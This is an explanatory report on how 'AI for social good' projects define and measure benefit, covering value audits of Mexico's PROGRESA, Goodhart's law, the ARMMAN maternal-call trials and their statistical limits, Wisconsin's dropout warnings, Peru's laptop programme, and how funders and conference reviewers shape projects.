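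In Jordan, Human Rights Watch relied mainly on interviews, which can show how a particular family was left out but not how common that was. Aiken and colleagues could estimate how often their method failed, but a rejected applicant can't learn from a percentage what went wrong. Families in Jordan also could not work out which fact about them had decided their case, because the authorities did not publish the weight of each indicator.

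### Reading the weights back from a ranking

An outsider can sometimes infer what officials value from whom they choose to help, even when the officials don't disclose it. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for this and applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor rural households in 1997. Its officials first classified households as poor or not by income per person. They then built a score that approximated this classification from facts such as household size, language and housing. They showed the lists this produced to community meetings, which changed a few cases.

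A high place on such a list can mean either of two things. The programme may value that kind of household more, or the household may simply gain more from the money. The method separates these with a formula, which in simple form is:

*S* = *w* × (*b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + *b*₃*e*₃ + *a*)

*S* is the value the programme implicitly places on paying a given household. Each *e* is an effect of the payment on that household, here on consumption, children's sick days and missed school days. Each *b* is how much that effect counts, and *a* is the value of making the payment regardless of its effects. The weight *w* is how much the household's gains count compared with other people's, as in a social welfare function.

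Suppose food is the only effect and *a* is zero. A payment would give household A 20 extra meals and household B 10. If officials rank A first, they may value meals for the two households equally, or even value A's somewhat less. If they rank B first, they must value a meal for B more than twice as much as a meal for A. A single comparison only sets a limit on these relative values, but thousands together allow a fairly precise estimate.

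The researchers needed to know the programme's effects, which they could estimate because Mexico had introduced it in stages. Officials randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation to start in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two groups to estimate how much different kinds of households gained. They then looked for the values of *w*, *b* and *a* that best explained how the score had ranked 7,767 households.

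The score gave indigenous households about 60% higher priority than otherwise similar ones, but indigenous households also gained much more from the payments. After accounting for this difference, the researchers found that the score put about 17% less weight on an indigenous household's gains than on anyone else's. A revised score in 2003 implied a slightly higher weight, as did the answers of several hundred Mexican residents the researchers surveyed in 2023. The 1999 score did give extra weight to poorer households, larger households and those whose head had less education.

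The researchers also calculated whom the programme would have chosen if it had valued only one effect. Valuing only school attendance would have favoured smaller and richer households, while valuing only consumption would have moved indigenous and poorer households up the list. PROGRESA's documents described relieving poverty and improving poor children's health and education as if these goals went together. Scoring households involved trading one goal off against another, and the documents did not explain to families how the score did this.

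These values would justify the ranking, but they may not be values that anyone held. Officials could have misjudged who would gain, for example. The method also needs a household characteristic that changes the effects but that officials did not care about in itself. The researchers used details of household members' ages and sexes. If officials did care about, say, older women in the household, that concern would appear in the estimates as concern for something else.

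The results also depend on how the auditor measures gains. In the main analysis, a 10% rise in consumption counts equally whether a household is rich or poor. When the researchers measured gains in pesos instead, the weight on indigenous households became positive, though still much smaller than the ranking suggested. The evidence that PROGRESA slightly undervalued indigenous households is therefore fragile, but the finding that they ranked high largely because of how much they gained looks considerably stronger.

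The researchers call this a value audit. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), their summary for a general audience, they suggest that a local charity could audit a proposed vaccine allocation without the government's permission and take the results to a public hearing. That seems feasible where someone has run a trial and the ranking is public. Jordanian families would have found an audit harder to carry out, because an auditor would need the rankings and an estimate of how much different families gained.

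### Goodhart's law

A measure that was sound when a project began can become unsound because people respond to it. Floridi and colleagues quote the usual summary of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Good teaching tends to raise test scores, so a rise in scores is some evidence of good teaching as long as no rewards or penalties depend on it. Many American school districts began to use teacher ratings based on these scores to distribute resources and decide whether teachers kept their jobs. According to Jacobs and Wallach, schools responded by manipulating their scores, and teachers concentrated on the test at the expense of a broader curriculum. Scores could then rise without pupils learning more, so they became weaker evidence of good teaching as people got better at raising them.

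The ratings may also have pushed teachers away from the children who most needed them. One widely used model consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more pupils who were poor, had special needs or were still learning English. A teacher worried about losing a job could lower that risk by moving to a richer school.

In the care-management software, by contrast, the label was wrong from the start and nobody had manipulated anything. A validity test before launch could have caught that error, but not the change in teachers' behaviour, which began only once the scores had consequences. A project that attaches rewards or penalties to a number therefore needs to check that number again later, preferably against something that carries no reward, such as an occasional test of a random sample of pupils.

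Hiding the formula to prevent manipulation would have made legitimate complaints harder, and many teachers already had no way to contest their scores.

### In defence of imperfect measures

Despite these failures, the best reason to keep reducing social good to numbers is that a stated judgement is at least open to challenge. Defenders of net benefit make the same argument about elephants and patients. A nurse's impression of who needs help may be just as biased as a forecast of spending, but no researcher can run it again on 3.7 million patients. Outsiders could criticise the care-management software because it had a definite label. They could name the error, measure it and test a replacement. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable", and the manufacturer's 84% reduction supports their conclusion.

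But only people with access to the label could criticise it. Patients generally did not know the software existed, and the researchers needed hospital records that few outsiders obtain. Jacobs and Wallach add that putting a dispute about values into mathematics can hide it from the people it affects most. The defence therefore works when a measure is published in terms those people can follow, and when somebody has both the power and a reason to change it. Takaful used a precise formula, but its weights were unpublished, so applicants could challenge it little more easily than an official's hunch.

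The defence is also weaker when people disagree about the construct itself. In the care-management case, everyone could accept that the programme should find patients in need, and so could agree that a better label was an improvement. The dispute over COMPAS was about what counts as fair. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. The company replied that a high score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both statements were true, and researchers have since proved that when the groups' rearrest rates differ, a system like this cannot have both equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for each group. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, whether the company, a court or voters, and more accurate data would not settle that question.

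## Testing whether people are better off

A better label helps a project choose the right people, but someone still has to help them. The comparison of labels for the care-management software showed which patients would get a place in the programme. It did not test whether a place made anyone healthier, which also depended on how much time the nurses had and whether patients could follow their advice.

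Few projects test whether they leave people better off. In the 2026 survey of 112 papers, only a quarter reported any deployment or test with real users. Five years earlier, Kshirsagar and colleagues observed "many more press releases, blog posts, and promising published results" than working systems that did good. They explained that the technical team often doesn't see what happens in the field. The results that a partner organisation cares about can also be several steps removed from the model's output.

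### Four levels of evaluation

The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), from the think tank Center for Global Development, divides those steps into four levels. The Center drew on 30 experts in computing, economics, gender studies and development. It wanted to connect technical teams, who often overlook impact, with impact evaluators, who may neglect the technology. The guidance is for generative AI, which produces text, speech or images, but most of it would suit other systems too. A policy brief sets a minimum test for each level and names who should lead it.

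| Level | Question | Minimum test | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System | Does the AI perform as intended? | Experts review its responses to at least 30–50 typical inputs, using two or three criteria with pass marks and a safety measure | AI engineers |
| 2. Use | Do people use the product and come back? | Record first and repeated use, talk to users, and try out improvements on some of them | Product managers |
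| 3. Behaviour | Does it change what users think, feel or do? | Track one important change and one early sign of harm, combine usage data with a short survey, and check the result outside the product | User researchers and behavioural scientists |
| 4. Development outcome | Does it improve health, learning, income or the like? | Compare users with a counterfactual, in a sample large enough to study groups such as women; limit the versions tested; record costs | Policy researchers, economists and other social scientists, ideally with independent evaluators |

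In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, Abrol, Chia and colleagues illustrate an earlier version of this scheme with a helpline for pregnant women. A woman writes that her mother-in-law is angry with her and her husband for moving too far away. The AI replies that this does not appear to be medical and asks for a question about her health. The reference answer, written by a person, says that mental health matters too and suggests counselling. The AI's reply scores four out of five for relevance and three each for empathy and completeness, or 67% overall.

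A helpline could score 95% on such a test and still fail at the next level because women try it once and never return. Women could also use it every day without changing what they do, or follow its advice and be no healthier because the clinic has run out of medicine. Testing at separate levels is useful mainly because it shows where a project has stopped working, and because the early tests are much cheaper than the last one.

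At several levels, the team interviews, surveys or observes affected people as users, but the brief does not list them among those who lead at any level. Who leads matters even for the technical test, because someone has to decide what an empathetic reply is and how much empathy is enough. Under the minimum standard, the team sets the pass mark in consultation with "product and business owners". Abrol and colleagues mention that representative users sometimes write the model answers, which would give users such as the woman with the angry mother-in-law some influence over the standard.

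In 2020, Shi and colleagues proposed three levels of evaluation. The first uses measures that suit the problem. For example, a school that can help only 50 pupils needs to know how many of the 50 at the top of its list are really at risk, which a model's average accuracy across all pupils doesn't show. The second is a field test against current practice. Their example was a randomised trial of patrol schedules on the Los Angeles metro, but they considered a trial without randomisation much better than none. The third covers effects beyond the immediate problem. If wardens stop poaching, for instance, the poachers may turn to other crimes to replace the income.

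The Center's scheme is more detailed about what happens in the field, because it separates use, behaviour and outcomes. But it has no separate level for effects on people outside the project, such as the villagers whom the former poachers might rob. Shi and colleagues applied their own levels in 2020 and judged that many projects had not reached even the first and that almost none had gone further.

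### How ARMMAN chose whom to call

The invented telephone charity closely resembles ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit whose mMitra programme sends women recorded health messages that last a minute or two. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone only some of the women. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that chose whom to call each week. The system served more than 350,000 mothers, and the project ended in summer 2025.

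The system counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. From details such as her age, education, income and stage of pregnancy, a model predicts how likely she is to be engaged next week, with and without a call. The system then looks for the plan that achieves the most engaged weeks over time:

maximise E[ Σ*ₜ* *γᵗ* Σ*ᵢ* *s*(*i*,*t*) ], with at most *K* calls a week

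Here *s*(*i*,*t*) is 1 if woman *i* is engaged in week *t* and 0 otherwise. The number *γ* is slightly below 1, so later weeks count a little less, and E means the expected value.

Finding the best plan exactly is impractical with thousands of women, so the system scores each woman separately, using a measure called a Whittle index. If the planner earned a bonus for not calling a woman, her score would be the smallest bonus that made not calling her as attractive as calling her. The score is low for women who would listen without a call and for women who would not listen even after one. Health workers phone the women with the highest scores.

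Nothing in this objective represents health, so a woman with severe anaemia gets no extra priority.

The system did increase listening. Verma and colleagues report a seven-week trial with 23,003 women. Compared with making no calls, phoning the women the model selected reduced the fall in engagement by 32%. Phoning women in rotation reduced it by only 5%, which could easily be due to chance. A later trial divided 9,000 women into three equal groups. A newer version of the model, trained to make good selections instead of accurate predictions, reduced the fall by 31%, while the older version reduced it by 10% with the same number of calls. It therefore mattered whom the health workers phoned, at least for listening.

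### Whether the calls improved health

Listening more should help if the messages are useful, and some evidence suggests they are. ARMMAN cites a study in the slums of Mumbai that found better infant care and maternal knowledge, and a positive trend in birth weight. But that study tested the messages as a whole, and a call from a health worker may add only a little to what a woman hears. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study in which women who got a call listened for about seven seconds longer per message, or about a minute and a half in total over the next 12 messages.

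The pilot study did not establish a clear difference in health knowledge or behaviour, even though its method was biased towards finding a benefit from the calls. The final comparison was only between 218 women whose listening had risen relative to other women's after a call and 218 similar women who had not been due a call. A woman might have started listening more because a scare at the clinic made her pay attention to her health. She would then probably do better in a health survey whether or not the call had helped.

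*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a better trial. The researchers took 34,453 women who had registered in the last three months of 2023 and randomly split each month's group in half. All the women continued to receive recorded messages. The system selected 4,495 women from each half, but health workers phoned only those selected from one half. The researchers could then compare the two selected groups.

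The evidence on health comes from at most 1,551 women, fewer than one in 20 of those who had registered. Of the 4,495 women due a call, 3,469 answered it. The researchers wanted to ask about the weeks after birth, so they excluded women who had delivered before the calls. This left 1,496 women in the group that got calls and 1,901 in the control group. Interviewers, who did not know which group a woman belonged to, completed the survey with 701 women from the call group and 850 from the control group.

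Listening rose by 3.6% among the women who got a call, comparing the eight weeks after it with the eight weeks before, and fell by 8.5% in the control group. The researchers also reported significant improvements on three health questions. The results for these three, and for two others that help to interpret them, were as follows:

| Survey question | Control group | Group that got calls | p-value |
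|---|---|---|---|
| Baby's birth weight was 2.5 or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby should be fed at night | 98.2% | 96.2% | 0.103 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the calls had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The results for calcium and birth weight are significant, but the result for iron is not. The night-feeding result is almost as strong as the iron result but in the opposite direction, so anyone who counts iron as a benefit of the calls should also consider whether the calls made mothers' knowledge of night feeding worse.

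Even the two significant results are weak evidence, because the researchers tabulated 22 questions. If the calls had affected none of the answers and the answers were unrelated to each other, at least two would still pass the 0.05 threshold about 30% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of questions, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0023. None of the 22 results meets it. Birth weight would have passed a less strict correction if the researchers had committed in advance to testing only the three questions they highlighted, but they say they highlighted these three because the improvements were significant.

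The birth-weight question also has a construct validity problem. The researchers treated it as a test of knowledge but counted only answers of 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more as correct, so a mother who accurately reported that her baby weighed 2.2 kg would get it wrong. Nearly all the women in both groups said they knew the weight, so the difference in scores may mean that the babies in one group were heavier. Heavier babies would be a more important finding than better knowledge if the calls had caused the difference, but confirming the difference in weight would require clinic records.

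The results in the table cover only women who registered in October and November. Among those who registered in December, more than a third of the total, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. They explain that the December women already listened more, so they had less to learn from additional listening. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and the trial does not show whether it is right.

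The other problem is that the group that got calls included only women who had answered the health worker's call, while the control group also included women who would not have answered. People who answer calls from a charity are probably easier to reach and perhaps more interested in its advice. The researchers matched women with similar scores, but the score was designed to predict listening to recordings, so two women with the same score could still differ in whether they would answer a live call. The bias may be modest, because everyone in the comparison had answered the survey call.

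They could have avoided this bias by comparing everyone due a call with everyone who would have been due one. They rejected that approach because women who never answered would dilute the effect, but a standard way to correct for this is to divide the difference by the share of women who answered, which was about 77%. If calcium use were four percentage points higher among everyone due a call, and the calls affected only women who answered, the effect on those women would be 4 ÷ 0.77, or about 5.2 points.

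The calls may still plausibly have helped some mothers keep taking supplements, but the trial does not establish that they did. Fifteen of the 22 differences favoured the women who got the calls, and the survey was too small to detect modest benefits reliably. A trial would need about 1,250 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in iron use from 23.4% to 28.3%.

Even if the calls did help, the trial could not show how much of the benefit was due to AI, because the control group got no calls. Health workers might have achieved the same improvement by phoning women at random. The benefit might also have come from the conversation with a health worker rather than from the extra listening. Taking calcium is still a behaviour, the third of the Center's four levels, and the researchers did not directly measure anaemia, bone density or any other aspect of the mothers' health.

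Verma and colleagues made stronger claims when they summarised the project the following year. Four of the five had also worked on the trial. They describe all three improvements as significant, including the one for iron, and do not mention the December group's result. They conclude that greater engagement "translates directly" into better health behaviour. A charity that read only this summary might pay for a similar system, believing that the effect on health behaviour was settled.

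The published results are still unusually easy to check, because Dasgupta and colleagues printed all 22 questions with their scores and p-values. A follow-up could fix most of the problems at moderate cost. Researchers would choose two or three questions in advance, analyse everyone on both lists, and add a third group in which health workers phoned women at random. Testing the blood of a sample of the mothers for iron would add evidence that doesn't depend on what they report about themselves.

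### An accurate warning in Wisconsin

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department introduced a system to warn schools which pupils might not finish high school. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school to rate the risk that a pupil in the middle grades would not graduate on time as low, moderate or high. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data.

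The predictions were good. Nearly 97% of the pupils whom the system rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just either side of a risk threshold. These pupils were almost identical, but those on the riskier side were supposed to get priority for help. A higher risk category may have raised their chance of graduating on time by 5%. The 95% confidence interval ran from -2% to 12%, so the true effect could have been a useful gain, nothing or a slight loss.

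The estimate applies to pupils near a threshold. Those far above it might have gained more from a warning, or less if teachers already knew they were struggling.

One likely reason for the unclear result is that schools did not know what to do with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never gave schools set guidance on how to act on them and did not systematically record what help pupils received. During the 11 years the state used the system, until 2023, it could check how well the system identified pupils at risk but knew little about what happened to them afterwards.

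Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Adding a pupil's own test scores and absences to information about their school and district improved the predictions only slightly. The researchers calculated that the state could have achieved at least as much by directing help to struggling schools, which would also have been cheaper and easier to explain. The calculation assumes that the help works about equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. The researchers warn against applying the conclusion to very different places, such as New York City.

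J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluation, gives a similar example from India in *AI for social good: An evidence-informed agenda*. A machine-learning tool detected tax fraud more accurately than existing methods, but the government did not collect more tax, partly because its procedures made it hard for officials to act on the findings.

### A laptop for every child in Peru

One Laptop per Child, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, aimed to give children in poor regions a cheap, sturdy computer of their own. Peru bought about 900,000 of the laptops, more than any other country, at roughly $200 each.

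An early trial covered 318 rural schools. According to *LLMersion* (2026), the programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but after 15 months it had no measurable effect on mathematics or language scores. There was some weaker evidence that general cognitive skills improved. Supporters could still reasonably argue that teachers needed more time to learn to use the machines.

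*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested that argument in a separate group of 531 rural primary schools, following the schools and their pupils for ten years. It found no significant effect on academic performance, completion of primary or secondary school, or university attendance. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), the researchers' summary for a general audience, reports that they could rule out average gains of more than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading, which are very small. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was one percentage point lower in schools with the laptops.

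The control schools also received some laptops from 2011 onwards and had 0.4 per pupil by 2019. The trial therefore compares schools with many laptops to schools with fewer, which may hide part of any effect, though the difference in access remained large.

The children learned to use the laptops, so a project that measured only digital skills would have reported a success. The programme seems to have failed in the classroom. Its teachers were much more likely to say they had received training, but the training did not improve their digital skills, and they made little use of the laptops in lessons.

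Cueto and colleagues were also more cautious than the ARMMAN researchers about testing many outcomes. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of the article, *Laptops in the Long-Run*, that pupils with laptops were 2.2 percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time and 3.1 points less likely to finish secondary school on time. They warned that these losses were no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The abstract of the 2025 version does not mention the losses.

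### Whether randomised trials suit products that keep changing

A ten-year study suits a laptop that stays much the same, but a company may replace the model underlying its chatbot several times during a much shorter trial. The result would then describe a product that no longer exists. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* argues that relying on one-off evaluations means missing the chance to keep improving a product as the model, the product itself and its users change.

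Abrol and colleagues advise funders not to demand impact evaluations too early, because a chatbot that is unreliable or unused is unlikely to improve anyone's health or income, and a team can find such problems quickly with cheaper tests. A product that needed only a few more months of work might also fail an early trial.

But they still consider randomised trials the most credible way to measure a product's effects. Without them, they argue, funders may spend too much on products that "feel good" and too little on those that do good. J-PAL supports this view with two past examples, laptops in classrooms and clean cookstoves, which both seemed very promising at first but often disappointed.

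The Peruvian result shows how this dispute can arise. *LLMersion* proposes an AI language tutor that runs on inexpensive home computers, and it argues that the hardware in the trials lacked software able to do a teacher's work. In 2012 no program that could run on such a machine could hold a conversation with a child or correct a sentence. If that was the main obstacle, the trials are weak evidence about how a similar laptop with a good AI tutor would perform. This is a fair point, but it only justifies running another trial, and the people making it have a product to promote.

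Some obstacles also remain from one version of a product to the next. A better model would not have given Wisconsin's schools a way to help a pupil at risk, or changed the procedures that held up India's tax officials. A trial can therefore reveal problems that will affect the next version too, if the researchers also study how people used the product. In Peru, comparing average test scores alone would not have revealed that teachers rarely used the laptops.

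Researchers can also adapt trials to products that change. The Center recommends testing one or a few frozen versions and recording which version each person used. Freezing gives a clear result for that version, but people in the trial may miss improvements that everyone else is getting. Researchers can instead keep a hold-out group, which goes without the product while other people receive every update. Suppose 150 villages get a farming app at once and 50 villages, chosen at random, wait two years. The difference in harvests would measure the combined effect of the app and its updates, but it wouldn't show which update mattered. Assigning whole villages also makes it less likely that farmers with the app will share its advice with the comparison group. The drawback is that 50 villages have to wait, but this is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the app works, or when the project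 could not reach every village at once anyway.

Trials of AI products have also found benefits. Abrol and colleagues describe a trial of Letrus, an AI platform that gives students feedback on their essays, in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Students who used it wrote more essays, had more individual contact with their teachers and scored higher on a national writing test than those who did not. This was partly because teachers could leave routine feedback to the software. The state then expanded Letrus to all its schools, and six other Brazilian states now use it.

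J-PAL also reports that pregnant women in Kenya who received health messages and access to an AI-powered helpdesk knew more, prepared better for the birth and took better care of themselves and their newborns. This is closer to what ARMMAN hoped for. However, the women received the messages and the helpdesk together, so the finding does not show how much the AI added. Success in one place also may not carry over to another. A chatbot for new students raised on-time enrolment at one American university, but elsewhere it helped only some students.

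Digital Green is combining quick tests with slower ones to evaluate FarmerChat, its generative AI service, which has advised about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. It tested the model's answers about crops and raised average recall, the share of the correct information the model retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5. Removing a long registration form increased completed sign-ups by 21%. In a survey in Kenya, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice. According to the Center's account, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, this survey made the team confident enough to commit to randomised trials, which are now under way with two research institutions.

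The survey covered only people who used the service, and some of them would have planted a new crop or bought fertiliser anyway. The trials should show whether the service makes farmers better off. If it doesn't, the earlier measurements will help the team find out whether farmers ignored the advice or followed it and gained nothing.

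## Who sets the definition in practice

Other people have usually settled what a project is for before researchers run a trial. In one case, an international development organisation applied to a technology company for help with AI and proposed several ideas. The company chose one that was not the organisation's priority, according to a staff member interviewed for *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024). The grant provided a student research team for three months, so the staff could propose only what seemed feasible in that time. The project led to a publication about a model for analysing policy documents, but the organisation never used the model.

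Not every project runs in this order, but many do, and each group arrives to find some of the choices already made.

| Who arrives | What others have usually settled | What the newcomers can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Funder (a company, government or foundation) | Little, apart from its own remit and budget | The field, the region, who may apply, how long the money lasts, and whether the answer must involve AI |
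| Research team | The field, the deadline and the use of AI | The exact problem, the method and the measure of success |
| Community organisation | Often the method, and sometimes the problem | What data to share and which mistakes to point out |
| Affected people | Almost everything | Whether to use the result, if they have a choice |

### What funders say they want

In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) studied how funders make the first of these choices. The researchers searched Google as an applicant might, combining phrases such as "public health" and "equity" with words for AI and for grants. The search returned 296 links, and they followed references on those pages to further programmes. They kept documents published by funders that dealt with a social problem and gave practical details such as the amount of money and who could apply.

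This left 35 documents: 19 calls for proposals and 16 announcements of grants. They cover 23 funders and about $410 million, and almost all date from 2017 to 2025. Government agencies, foundations, non-profits and technology companies each account for at least seven of the documents. All the funders have their headquarters in the Global North, although nine of the programmes were for Africa.

The lead author coded every document and a colleague reviewed each set of codes. The team then arranged the themes on a scale from "techno-centric", where funders emphasise what the technology can do, to "balanced", where they give equal attention to the setting in which people will use it. The researchers did not count how many documents fell at each point on the scale, so they report their findings in terms such as "several" or "a few". They also say that they began from the view that these partnerships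 are unequal. Someone who began from a different view might have sorted some passages differently.

Most of the funders named very large problems, such as public health or economic development, and few explained what they meant by AI. In 2019 UNICEF invited start-ups to propose data science or AI that would "benefit humanity". One of its examples was using satellite images to map schools, and Lin and colleagues object that UNICEF did not say in the call whom such a map would help. UNICEF did have a use for the maps, since its Project Connect uses them to show where schools lack internet access. A vague call is therefore imperfect evidence of a funder's intentions, but applicants have no other information to rely on.

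Some funders came close to treating AI itself as a social good. The stated aim in one announcement of aid for Africa was to ensure that developing countries are "not left behind in the AI revolution". On that view, a project succeeds if it delivers AI, whether or not the AI benefits anyone.

Other funders were much more specific. Wellcome, a British health foundation, offered a prize for research on anxiety and depression in people aged 14 to 24, and told applicants they didn't need a new method if an existing one suited the question. The Mozilla Foundation asked whether AI could help catalogue environmental damage, and pointed out that AI itself has a large carbon footprint.

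### Google's criteria and the Lacuna Fund's

A funder's idea of success is clearer from its criteria for choosing winners than from its introduction. For its 2018 AI Impact Challenge, Google offered $25 million to 20 organisations, and its criteria included impact, use of AI, feasibility and scalability. To score well on impact, an applicant needed "a clear plan to deploy the AI model for real-world impact". Feasibility covered access to data, technical skill and the right partners. For scalability, Google suggested measures such as speed, accuracy and cost. A charity with a cheaper remedy that didn't use AI could not have won, no matter how many people the remedy would have helped.

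The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, offered $1 million in 2024 for language data from Africa and Latin America. It scored applicants on technical quality, feasibility and their "participatory approach". Applicants had to ensure that the local community would keep maintaining and using the dataset, and they had to share the benefits with that community or with the people who had supplied the data. The fund separately suggested that applicants set up a committee to look after the data.

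Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the Lacuna language call, so this is not simply a contrast between a company and a charity. Part of the difference probably comes from what each programme funded. Google wanted working systems, so it asked about deployment. Lacuna funded datasets, which help nobody until someone builds on them, so upkeep was an obvious concern. Lacuna's criteria also do not test whether people are better off. Speakers of a language could own and maintain an excellent collection of recordings for years without anyone making a useful product from it.

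### When funders expect communities to be consulted

Many of the funders encouraged applicants to involve the community, but most of these expected only consultation, in which people comment on a project but do not shape its purpose. Some mentioned community involvement only for the deployment stage. Google, for example, asked applicants to identify the partners and experts "needed for implementation". By then the team has chosen the problem and built the model, so it is too late for residents to object to the choice of problem.

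A few funders went further. For its African mental health prize, Wellcome required each team to include people who had lived with mental health problems, and engagement counted for 10% of an application's score. An earlier round for Britain and South Africa had attracted fewer South African applications than expected, so Wellcome held feedback sessions and gave a regional partner, the African Population and Health Research Center, the main role in developing the themes and leading the selection. The new round also gave teams more time and put a person with lived experience on the selection panel. This is the clearest case in the study of a funder involving others before it fixed the definition.

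Grant length also limits what a community can change. Grants ran from three months to five years, with a median of 18 months. Lin and colleagues note that building a relationship with a community can take months or years. Few funders offered money to keep a system running after deployment. No funder mentioned training in how to work with communities, though technical training was common.

The researchers read only documents in English and do not present their sample as representative. The most important limit is that they analysed what funders wrote but did not track which projects won funding or what became of them. Funded teams may take more care than a vaguely worded grant requires, or fail to carry out the consultation they promised.

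### Who may apply to company programmes

Eligibility rules matter as much as criteria, since only those who can apply get to propose a definition of social good. The rules vary considerably among four programmes listed by Lin and colleagues, three of them company programmes and one with company funding.

| Programme | Who could apply | What the funder offered | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, AI for Earth (2017) | Universities, non-governmental organisations and others | $50 million over five years | Environmental sustainability |
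| Amazon, Data for Social Sustainability (2021) | Full-time academics and permanent researchers at non-governmental organisations | On average up to $80,000, plus up to $20,000 of credit for Amazon's cloud, for one year | Protecting human rights |
| Google.org, Tech for Social Good (2023) | European organisations | €16 million in total, for up to six months | Sustainability, economic opportunity and cyber security |
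| Lacuna Fund, language data (2024, with Google.org support) | Non-profits, research institutions and social enterprises | $1 million, for 18 months | Language data for Africa and Latin America |

Amazon's rule is the narrowest. Migrant workers who wanted to document wage theft would have needed an academic or a staff researcher to apply for them, and that person would have framed the problem. Amazon also listed the results it hoped for, including publications, talks, code and blog posts. These are all outputs, and their most likely users are other researchers.

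Companies also influence projects through support in kind. Microsoft gave its grantees computing time on Azure, its own cloud service. This can be valuable to a small charity, but a team that builds its system on donated credit may have to pay Microsoft or rebuild the system when the credit runs out. Lin and colleagues cite research that describes AI for Earth as a form of greenwashing, and other research that describes Google's giving as a way to expand its market. These may be fair accounts of the companies' motives, but a model that helps protect a forest is still useful even if Microsoft benefits too.

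The shortest programmes leave the least time to rethink a problem. In 2025 Google.org offered $30 million through a six-month generative AI accelerator. Applicants had to want to use generative AI from the start, and would have had little time to discover that something else would work better.

### Two government definitions

Governments have defined social good both loosely and in some detail. The declaration from the India AI Impact Summit, for example, leaves the term undefined. It would probably have had fewer signatories with a more precise definition.

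In 2019, Science Foundation Ireland, a state agency, had to narrow down what counted as AI "for Societal Good" because it was awarding a prize of up to €2 million for it. It took its list of problems from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and left the details to the applicants, who had to be academic staff or researchers with a doctorate or equivalent. Each team also needed a "societal impact champion" with experience of the problem to help identify the challenge and advise on the solution. The agency expected teams to find their main measures of success by talking to "stakeholders and beneficiaries". The government therefore set the broad field and academics led the teams, but people closer to the problem had some say in what would count as success.

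Before the Indian summit, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, interviewed Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Birhane complained that such summits hardly discuss whether evidence supports the benefits companies promise, and urged governments to demand that evidence. Birhane would also drop the phrase "AI for social good" and support small community projects that make no such claim. Demanding evidence is sensible, but it still requires a definition of social good. A ministry that asks a company to prove that its tutoring software does good must first decide whether good means higher marks, fewer dropouts or happier children.

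### What academic reviewers reward

Research teams have some freedom within a funder's rules, but they also need to publish. In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue that the surest way to please reviewers has been to both invent a new method and deploy it. A researcher may therefore steer a partner towards a problem that needs a new method, even if the partner would gain more from something else. For example, a food bank may want to predict which families will miss a collection. A simple rule based on whether a family missed the last one would make a poor paper, but it may predict this almost as well as an elaborate model, and the food bank could maintain it without an engineer.

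Wilder and Zhou give no figures on how often this steering happens, but the published review criteria of AAAI, the main American AI association, rewarded it. For the social impact track of its 2025 conference, AAAI (2024) told reviewers to rate a paper "poor" for novelty if it used existing methods. Its example of such a paper was one with a new experimental design and evaluation procedure. A team that ran a careful trial of a simple tool would have received the lowest mark for novelty, although it could have made up for this on other criteria.

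The rules have since changed. For the conference in February 2027, AAAI (2026) lists six criteria:

- the significance of the problem
- engagement with other literature, including work outside computer science
- significance to the AI community
- soundness
- how easily others can build on the work
- scope and promise for social impact

Novelty is no longer a separate criterion. A paper can now matter to the AI community by providing evidence of "when and why AI improves outcomes in practice", and it can have social impact by changing policy or how practitioners use AI. These criteria are close to what Wilder and Zhou asked for, and Wilder is now one of the track's two chairs.

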